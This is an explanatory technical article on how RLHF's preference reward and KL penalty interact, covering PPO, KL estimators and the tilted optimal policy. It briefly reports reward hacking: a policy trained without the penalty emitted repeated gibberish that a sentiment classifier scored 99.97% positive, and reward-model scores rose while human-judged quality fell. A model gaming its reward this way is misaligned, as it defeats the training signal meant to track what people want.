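# Do the preference reward and the KL penalty in RLHF combine additively in their effect on behaviour?

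## The two-part reward and four meanings of "additive"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers apply it after the model has learned from a large body of text, when it can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user wants. In the form that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, the training signal is the sum of a preference reward, which scores how much people would like a response, and a KL penalty, which deducts for how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself. Whether their effects on behaviour also add, so that the combined effect can be worked out from the effect of each part alone, depends a good deal on what "additive" means.

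RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a model after its initial training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, supplies the score. RLHF covers qualities for which nobody can write such a check. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give the example of a user who wants a funny reply. There is no formula for humour that training could maximise, but people can say which of two replies is funnier, and RLHF builds its score from such comparisons.

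### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT recipe, which has three steps. First, contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the token probabilities gives π(y|x), the probability that policy π writes the whole response y to the prompt x. Further training starts from the fine-tuned imitator produced in the first step. A frozen copy of that model is the reference policy, π_ref, and the deduction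 measures how far the policy being trained departs from it.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other, with the loss

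$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where σ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is therefore a log odds. A lead of one point means that the reward model expects a labeller to prefer that response about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The model learns people's choices only roughly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose data they had held out, the models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a perfect score was never on offer.

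The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO collects a batch of outputs from the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the result was than a second network, the value function, had predicted. It then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the rest. Large steps on one batch can wreck a policy, so PPO clips the incentive. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction (20% in InstructGPT) in the direction its advantage favours, PPO gives no incentive to move it further that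 way. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says that clipping approximates a limit on the size of each update without the heavy computation that earlier methods needed.

PPO's clip and the KL penalty in RLHF are easy to confuse because both restrain changes to the policy. The clip restrains change from the previous batch's policy, so changes can accumulate without limit over thousands of batches, whereas the KL penalty measures change from a model that stays frozen throughout training. Schulman and colleagues also tried a penalty in place of the clip, but it too was based on change from the previous batch's policy.

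### The InstructGPT objective

Written out in full, the quantity that InstructGPT's training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first expectation runs over prompts and the responses that the policy writes to them. It contains the preference reward and the KL penalty, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optional last term rewards the policy for assigning high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had lowered the model's results on some public language benchmarks. They used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, or γ = 0 for the version without the pretraining term. From here on, "the sum" refers to the one inside the first bracket.

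The penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes each half the time, and training has moved the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

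in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Response A has become more likely than before and contributes a positive amount. B has become less likely and contributes a negative one, but the policy seldom writes B, so the total stays positive. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree exactly. A policy that always wrote A would stand at ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The measure is also lopsided: averaging over the reference policy's outputs instead, with the ratio turned over, gives 0.511 for the same pair of policies. RLHF uses the version that averages over what the trained policy writes.

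With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty takes one point off a response's reward when the log ratio is 50 nats, which means that the policy has made the response about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable as the reference policy did. Over a response of 200 tokens, that is an average factor of only about 1.28 per token.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than RLHF for language. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used small recurrent networks that had learned from data to write melodies or text strings that encode molecules. They had a hand-made reward for melodies that obeyed rules of music theory, but they did not trust it to capture everything that makes a tune worth hearing. So they kept a frozen copy of the trained network and trained a second one to maximise the reward divided by a constant, minus the KL divergence from the copy. Multiplying this objective by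 the constant puts the constant in the place of β. They borrowed the form from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward while staying near a prior policy.

Their paper also shows that the negative of the penalty is the sum of two terms. The first, β log π_ref(y|x), is a bonus for text that is likely under the original model. The second, −β log π(y|x), is on average an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the output distribution spread out. With the likelihood bonus alone, the best policy is deterministic. The entropy bonus favours varied output, which Jaques and colleagues wanted for music and molecules.

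Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to GPT-2 and to rewards learned from people's choices. They expected it to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy among texts for which the reward model's scores were still meaningful. In their story-continuation tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style. An appendix describes a run without the penalty, in which the reward was a sentiment classifier's score. The policy continued quite different story openings with the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced a different sort of gibberish with the same score.

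A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same combined reward in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The penalty was meant to keep the policy exploring, so that it would not collapse onto a single kind of output, and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues later used the same penalty and gave one reason for it, which was to reduce over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as judged by people falls.

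### Four tests of additivity

"Do the two terms combine additively?" could mean at least four things, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

1. The reward numbers add. For every prompt and response, the combined reward equals the preference reward minus the KL penalty, with no further term that depends on both.
2. The updates add. The change that a training step makes to the model's parameters equals the change that the preference reward would have caused by itself plus the change that the penalty would have caused by itself, from the same parameters and the same batch.
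3. The optimal policy is a sum on some scale. There is a function g, the same for all responses, such that g(π*(y|x)) splits into a part that comes from the reference policy and a part that comes from the reward, where π* is the policy that maximises the combined reward. The choice of g matters, because quantities that multiply on one scale add on a logarithmic one, and users meet probabilities rather than their logarithms.
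4. The behavioural effects add. Take any property that one can measure in the model's outputs, such as average length, the share of positive sentences or the rate at which people prefer them to a baseline. Under both terms together it equals the starting value plus the change that each term causes alone.

The first two concern the machinery of training and the third an ideal end point that real training may not reach. The fourth is what a developer would most like to have, since it would allow her to study the terms one at a time and add up the findings. Write B₀ for the value of the property before reinforcement learning. The fourth test then requires

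$$B_{\text{both}} = B_0 + (B_{\text{reward alone}} - B_0) + (B_{\text{penalty alone}} - B_0)$$

which is what a statistician means by two treatments that do not interact.

Read literally, this equation fails even without an experiment, because training on the penalty alone changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the supervised model and measured the penalty from that same model, as Ziegler and colleagues had done with theirs. At the first step, π and π_ref are therefore identical, and the log ratio of every possible response is log 1, or zero. Without the preference reward, every response gets a reward of zero, so PPO has no signal to make any of them more likely. Training can't find a better policy elsewhere either, because the divergence is zero at the reference policy and positive everywhere else. In a real run, a badly initialised value function might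 shift the parameters a little at the start, but the penalty would then push them back.

So the last bracket in the equation is zero, which leaves B_both = B_reward alone. If the effects were additive, adding the KL penalty to the preference reward would not change the resulting model, whether β was 0.02 or 20. That is hard to reconcile with the gibberish Ziegler and colleagues got when they left the penalty out.

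The prompt with two responses is a simple example of the same failure. Suppose the reference policy produces A half the time, the reward model scores A higher than B, and training reaches the optimum in each case.

| Share of A at the optimum | Without preference reward | With preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without KL penalty | 50% (no training) | 100% |
| With KL penalty | 50% | additive prediction: 100%; actual: between 50% and 100% |

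With both terms in place, the policy moves above 50% for A because the first small shift towards A raises the expected reward and adds almost no divergence. It stops short of 100% because divergence rises faster with each further percentage point, and the rate grows without limit as B's share approaches zero. The stopping point depends on β and on the gap between the two scores.

Measuring the KL penalty's effect from a different starting point does not fix the fourth test. The penalty has a large effect if it is switched on after the preference reward has moved the policy, but that is its effect given the reward, and the test requires its effect alone. The problem is also specific to a penalty that measures distance from the policy where training begins. InstructGPT's pretraining term would change the model by itself, since a policy fresh from supervised fine-tuning can still learn to assign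 more probability to ordinary text.

Effects that do not add can still be predictable. The resistances of two resistors in parallel do not add, for example, but a formula gives their combined resistance. The remaining question for RLHF is whether the interaction between the reward and the penalty is also predictable. In a strong sense, this would mean that a rule could give the trained model's behaviour from the reference policy, the reward scores and β. In a weaker sense, it would mean that researchers could fit a curve to a few training runs and use it to predict the results of new ones.

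## How the two terms become one training signal

Before PPO updates the policy, the training code merges the preference reward and the KL penalty into one list of numbers, with one number per response token. The rest of the update works from that list, so whether updates add, the second of the four tests, depends on what the code does with it.

### One response, token by token

Because token probabilities multiply, the log ratio for a whole response is a sum over tokens:

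$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is everything before it, and T is the number of tokens. After the policy has sampled a response, the code computes the log ratio ℓ_t of the two models' probabilities for each token and multiplies it by −β to get that token's share of the penalty. It then adds the preference score to the reward for the end-of-response token only, as *Back to Basics* (2024) describes, so the reward for every earlier token is just its share of the penalty.

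Suppose a user asks when a shop closes on Sundays, and the policy answers with four tokens: "Usually", "at", "noon" and the end marker. The preference score is 1.0 and β is 0.1, five times InstructGPT's value, so that the effect is easy to see.

| Token | π | π_ref | ℓ_t | −βℓ_t | Reward for the token | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Usually" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.693 | −0.069 | −0.069 | 0.803 |
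| "at" | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.511 | +0.051 | +0.051 | 0.872 |
| "noon" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.609 | −0.161 | −0.161 | 0.821 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.182 | −0.018 | 1 − 0.018 = 0.982 | 0.982 |

The log ratios sum to 1.974, so the policy is 7.2 times as likely as the reference policy to write this response. The penalty is 0.197, and the combined reward is 0.803.

Training has made the policy less likely than the reference policy to write "at" in this position, so the log ratio is negative and subtracting it as a penalty increases the reward. This encourages the policy to write "at" more often, which brings it back towards the reference. The average log ratio over all the tokens that the policy might write can't be negative, but the code uses only the log ratio for the token that the policy did write, which can be.

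The last column holds each token's return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, so a token gets no credit or blame for earlier rewards. A token's advantage is its return minus the value function's forecast. If the forecasts before the four tokens were 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.85, the advantages would be 0.303, 0.272, −0.079 and 0.132. PPO would then make "noon" less likely and the other three tokens more likely. Without the penalty of 0.161 on "noon", the return from that point would have been 0.982, which is above the forecast, and PPO would have made "noon" more likely too.

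### Why a single update is additive

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient of the expected reward by multiplying each response's reward by ∇log π(y|x) and averaging over responses. For the combined reward this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

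The first expectation is the gradient from the preference reward alone, and the second is the gradient from the penalty alone. The return at each token splits the same way. In the example, the preference reward contributes 1 to each of the four returns, and the penalty contributes −0.197, −0.128, −0.179 and −0.018.

An ordinary reward does not depend on the policy's parameters, but this one does, because the penalty contains π. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) marks the dependence by writing θ as a subscript on the reward. Differentiating the reward itself adds one more term, −β E[∇log π(y|x)]. It is always zero:

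$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the code can treat the penalty as a fixed number, like any other reward, and still get the right gradient on average. With a plain gradient step, test 2 passes exactly.

### Why a training run is not

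The preference reward and the KL penalty add at each training step, but their effects over a whole run do not, because the penalty changes as the policy moves. In the example of the prompt with two possible responses, suppose the reference policy writes A half the time, A scores one point more than B, and β is 0.5. If the only parameter is the log odds of A, and p is the policy's probability of writing A, the reward pushes the parameter up by p(1 − p), and the penalty pushes it down by p(1 − p) times β times the log odds.

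| Share of A | Push from preference reward | Push from penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | −0.089 | 0.121 |
| 88.1% | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0 |

Each total is the exact sum of its two parts. But a run with the penalty alone would stay in the first row, and a run with the preference reward alone would go past the last, so the two separate runs say nothing about where the joint run stops. (The stopping point is the optimum of the combined reward, for which there is an exact formula.)

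In this example, a developer could still predict the joint run by adding the effects of the two terms at every step. This is harder with the full PPO recipe because several of its parts process the combined signal nonlinearly.

Clipping is one of the steps that can make the joint effect of the two terms differ from the sum of their separate effects. PPO reuses each batch of responses, and Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, made four passes over every batch. On the first pass, the policy is still the one that wrote the responses, so the clip has no effect. Suppose that by a later pass a token has become 1.25 times as likely as when the policy sampled it, with the clip set at 20%. The preference reward contributes +0.3 to the token's advantage and the KL penalty contributes −0.4. The combined advantage is −0.1, and PPO pushes the token down with weight 0.1, since the clip never stops a correction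 back towards the old policy. If PPO were given the two parts separately, the clip would cut the +0.3 push to zero, because the token has already risen past the limit, but it would let the full −0.4 push through. The separate pushes would add up to −0.4, four times the joint one.

Normalisation has a similar effect. Many implementations divide rewards or advantages by their standard deviation to keep updates about the same size. Practitioners call this whitening when the result has unit variance. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an optional step that does this to the rewards in each minibatch, a small slice of the batch. The step leaves the mean unchanged, which matters because subtracting a constant from every token's reward would lower a long response's total reward more than a short one's. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the PPO in TRL,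 a widely used open-source library, normalises advantages instead. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, reports that normalising advantages within small minibatches made training unstable, so it normalises them over the whole batch.

Dividing the advantage by its standard deviation is a problem for additivity because that standard deviation depends on both terms. If the preference part of the advantage has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty part has 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated, their sum has about 1.12. Dividing by that shrinks the preference part to 89% of its size, whereas in a run on the preference reward alone it would keep its full size. In a run on the penalty alone, the code would double the penalty. It would scale a penalty with any other β to the same size, so the choice of β would have no effect. Dividing both parts by the same number preserves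 their proportions, so it changes the step's length but not its direction.

Rescaling the preference score once, before training, keeps the sum linear but changes what a given β means, because halving all the scores has the same effect on the balance between the two terms as doubling β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs, whereas Ouyang and colleagues only shifted them so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. *AlpacaFarm* notes that a suitable β depends on the scale of the scores, and uses 0.02 for rewards learned from people and 0.002 for rewards learned from simulated annotators. The scale may matter less in practice, since *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found PPO quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges, with β at 0.05 in most runs.

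Finally, the optimiser turns the gradient into a change of parameters. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, and *AlpacaFarm* also scales down any gradient whose length exceeds 1. Because of both operations, the update from the combined gradient generally differs from the sum of the updates that the reward and the KL penalty would produce separately.

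### When β itself responds to the reward

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence they wanted and let the code adjust β:

$$e=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+K e)$$

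They set K to 0.1, so β changes by at most 2% per update and takes at least 35 updates to double. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same rule, generally with K = 0.2.

Under this rule, the strength of the penalty depends on the preference reward. If a developer doubled every preference score, the policy would drift past the divergence target, and the rule would raise β until the divergence came back down. The developer therefore could not determine the penalty's contribution without knowing the scores. The rule can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that in PPO runs that began with β at 0.05, the reward started to fall partway through training. It attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far that the KL term came to dominate. Lambert writes that most modern implementations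 keep β constant.

### Length and timing

The preference score is one number however long the response is, but the penalty is a sum over tokens. If the log ratio averages 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.25 points from a response of 100 tokens and 5 points from one of 2,000. A preference score that easily outweighs the penalty on a short response can therefore be smaller than the penalty on a long one. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) raises this as an obstacle to training models to reason at length, and describes an extra reward for longer responses that offsets it. In those experiments, training with the extra reward consistently produced longer responses with better reasoning, while training without it worked only in some settings. However, a longer response doesn't incur a larger penalty if the trained model and the reference policy assign the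 same probability to each added token, because those tokens add zero to the sum.

This makes length one way the terms interact. Both influence how long the policy's responses become, and length then determines how much the penalty counts relative to the preference score.

The timing of the two terms also differs, since the penalty arrives at every token and the preference score only at the last. A discount factor, which shrinks rewards the further off they are, would hit the preference score hardest. At 0.99 per token, a score at the end of a 200-token response would count for only 13.5% of its value at the first token. RLHF implementations generally set the discount factor to 1, which avoids this, but many of them bring back a milder form of it when they estimate the advantage. The standard method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up one-step surprises:

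$$A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

R_t is the token's reward and V_t is the value function's forecast before that token. When λ is 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel and A_t is the return minus V_t, as in the four-token example. *AlpacaFarm* used that setting. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* used λ = 0.95. At that value, the final reward of a 200-token response enters the first token's advantage directly with a weight of about 0.00004, while the first token's own penalty has a weight of 1.

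Early tokens rely on the value function for most of their signal from the preference reward. Once it can predict the final score from a partial response, its prediction rises when the policy writes a promising token, and that rise credits the token immediately. If the value function predicts poorly, early tokens get a clear signal from the KL penalty but only a faint one from the preference reward. With the predictions held fixed, the formula is still a weighted sum of rewards, so it does not break additivity by itself. But PPO trains the value function on the combined return, and a network fitted to a sum need not equal the sum of two networks fitted to the parts.

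### Estimating the penalty

The log ratio ℓ_t is only an estimate of the divergence at position t, because it comes from the one token that the policy happened to write. Practitioners call it K1. John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, proposed an alternative in a blog post that they call K3:

$$\text{K1}=-\log u,\qquad \text{K3}=u-1-\log u,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

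K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average. K3 adds u − 1 to K1, and this term averages zero because u averages 1 over tokens drawn from the policy. In the two-response example with the policy at 90% A, K1 is 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, while K3 is 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B. Weighted 90 to 10, both average 0.368. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. It is also never negative, so it removes the bonus that a negative K1 gives. For the token "at" in the four-token response, K1 is −0.511 and K3 is 0.156.

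PPO uses K1 inside the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, instead puts its penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes a response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the others in the group. It then subtracts β times K3 from the clipped objective. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response instead of summing, so the penalty does not grow with length.

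This arrangement passes test 2 more easily than PPO does. GRPO normalises and clips only the reward part, then adds the gradient of its penalty term, so the two gradients add exactly for any given parameters and batch. However, the penalty term's gradient is not the gradient of the KL penalty itself.

To see why, take any estimate k of the divergence and differentiate its average. The policy appears twice in that average, since it determines which responses come up and also enters the formula for k. The product rule gives a term for each:

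$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big]$$

An estimate placed in the reward produces only the first term, because the code treats rewards as fixed numbers. Placing it in the loss produces only the second, because the software differentiates the formula but cannot differentiate the sampling. With K1, ∇k is ∇log π, which averages to zero, as the derivation for the combined reward showed. The first term is therefore the whole gradient, so K1 in the reward is correct. K1 in the loss has an expected gradient of zero, so it adds only noise.

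For K3, ∇k works out as (1 − u)∇log π. The part without u again averages zero. In the other part, multiplying by u converts an average over the policy's outputs into an average over the reference policy's, which leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the divergence measured in the opposite direction, which averages over what the reference policy writes. That divergence is also smallest where the two policies agree, but it balances differently against a reward. With A one point ahead and β at 0.5, the policy settles at 88.1% A under the usual penalty and 80.9% under the reversed one. If A leads by ten points, B keeps a share of about two in a billion under the usual penalty and 2.4% under the reversed one.

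K3 in the reward is the worst option. Its expected gradient is the correct gradient minus the gradient of the reversed divergence, and the subtracted part pushes the policy away from the reference. In the two-response example, the subtracted part is always larger than the correct gradient, so when the policy chooses A 90% of the time, the penalty would push it further towards A instead of holding it back.

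Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the results for both estimators in the loss and found such losses in open-source projects and in the pseudocode of well-known papers. They call the restraining effect of K3 in the loss incidental. Multiplying the u − 1 in K3 by any constant leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased, but in the loss that constant multiplies the strength of the penalty, so a constant of zero removes the penalty. Tang and Munos call the direction of the divergence a bug, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a design choice and show that K3 corresponds exactly to a version of the KL divergence for distributions that need not sum to one.

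Their paper also points out a problem specific to text. A loss that handles each token separately ignores how that token affects later ones. In the four-token response, writing "Usually" led to a position where "noon" incurred a large penalty. The return for "Usually" includes that later penalty and totals −0.197, while a token-level loss would count only the 0.069 penalty from "Usually" itself.

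### What the choice does in practice

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations of estimator and placement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. The reward came from checking the final answer, not from a learned preference score. They used a simple form of REINFORCE with no value function, in which the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. For every update, they sampled five new responses per prompt from the current policy, each limited to 1,024 tokens. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

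| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | Complete or partial collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty, and it did when training stayed stable. But its noise grows with β, and Llama became unstable at every value of β tested except 0.1. Qwen was less sensitive to the noise.

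Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable combinations on questions outside the training set, using two sets of mathematics problems as in-domain tests and college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions as out-of-domain tests. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with K1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher in-domain and 19.06% higher out-of-domain than Qwen trained with K3 in the loss. Llama also did better with K1 in the reward, but its gain was larger in-domain (15.94%) than out-of-domain (3.65%). These are relative improvements averaged over tasks, not percentage points.

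The paper attributes the advantage to the correct gradient, and a further experiment supports this explanation. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so the gradient is correct even for K3. With Qwen at β = 0.1, every combination with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss alone. Among these combinations, K3 in both places did best out-of-domain.

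K3 in the loss may, however, have scored lower partly because it was the stronger penalty at the same β. In both models, a larger β gave worse scores. The team also measured Qwen's divergence from the reference policy, averaging over the reference policy's outputs, and found that it was lower with K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues say that this measurement does not directly explain the gap. A comparison at equal divergence would help, and Tang and Munos made one for a weak penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001 and plotted training reward against KL divergence. The correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave similar curves, which they attributed to the two directions of the divergence being nearly equal when the policies are close. They found a clear difference when they left out the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter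 one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

Many large training runs are asynchronous: some machines generate responses with an older copy of the policy while others update the current one. In these runs, none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO's penalty is missing a necessary factor, the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy that generated it. Their corrected algorithm scored 52% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, against 41% for GRPO. But it also used different clipping and, unlike their GRPO baseline, periodically updated the reference policy, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the correction.

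Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations under these conditions too. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a given set of numbers, at three levels of delay and with β at only 0.005, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at the middle level. For both models, training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two combinations and without a penalty. On the later evaluations of Qwen2.5-7B, K1 in the reward again performed best.

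Papers from 2026 mostly agree with the diagnosis but propose different fixes. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives corrected losses for both directions of the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies K1 by ∇log π instead of differentiating it, which is equivalent to placing K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix in verl, a popular training library, which reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of another estimate, half the squared log ratio. That gradient is correct for a single token when the responses are fresh. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, advises putting K1 in the reward until libraries correct properly for older responses. It also warns that the same GRPO recipe gives different results in different libraries, because they average the loss over tokens and responses differently by default. Readers can therefore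 infer little about the strength of a penalty from a published β unless the paper also names the estimator, its placement and the averaging.

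## The optimal policy over whole responses

In the two-response example, training stopped when the policy wrote A 88.1% of the time, because at that point the pushes from the preference reward and the KL penalty cancelled. A formula gives this stopping point for any number of responses. It assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses and that training finds the best ones, so it describes the end of an ideal run. The third test of additivity is about this end point.

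### Deriving the tilted policy

Take a single prompt, and leave it out of the notation. The problem is to choose a probability π(y) for every response so as to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

Lagrange's method deals with the constraint by adding μ(1 − Σπ(y)) to the objective, where μ is an unknown number, and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

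$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\mu=0$$

The lone −β appears because π(y) occurs both in front of the logarithm and inside it. Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. The probabilities must sum to one, which determines the factor:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

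This is the tilted policy, which reweights each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β). The normaliser Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the objective has no other maximum.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets the same result without a multiplier. Solving the formula for r(y) and putting the answer back into the objective gives

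$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum, and its average combined reward is β log Z. The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) arrived at it independently in control theory before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

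### What adds: log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\pi^*(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

The first term comes from the reference policy and the second from the preference reward. The third depends on both, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

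The optimum therefore passes test 3 exactly on the log-odds scale. In the two-response example, the reference log-odds are zero and the reward adds 1/0.5 = 2, so A is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as B and has a probability of 88.1%.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Two responses with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) use this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* as their standard for what ideal reinforcement learning should preserve. The odds between two responses do not depend on the score of any third response.

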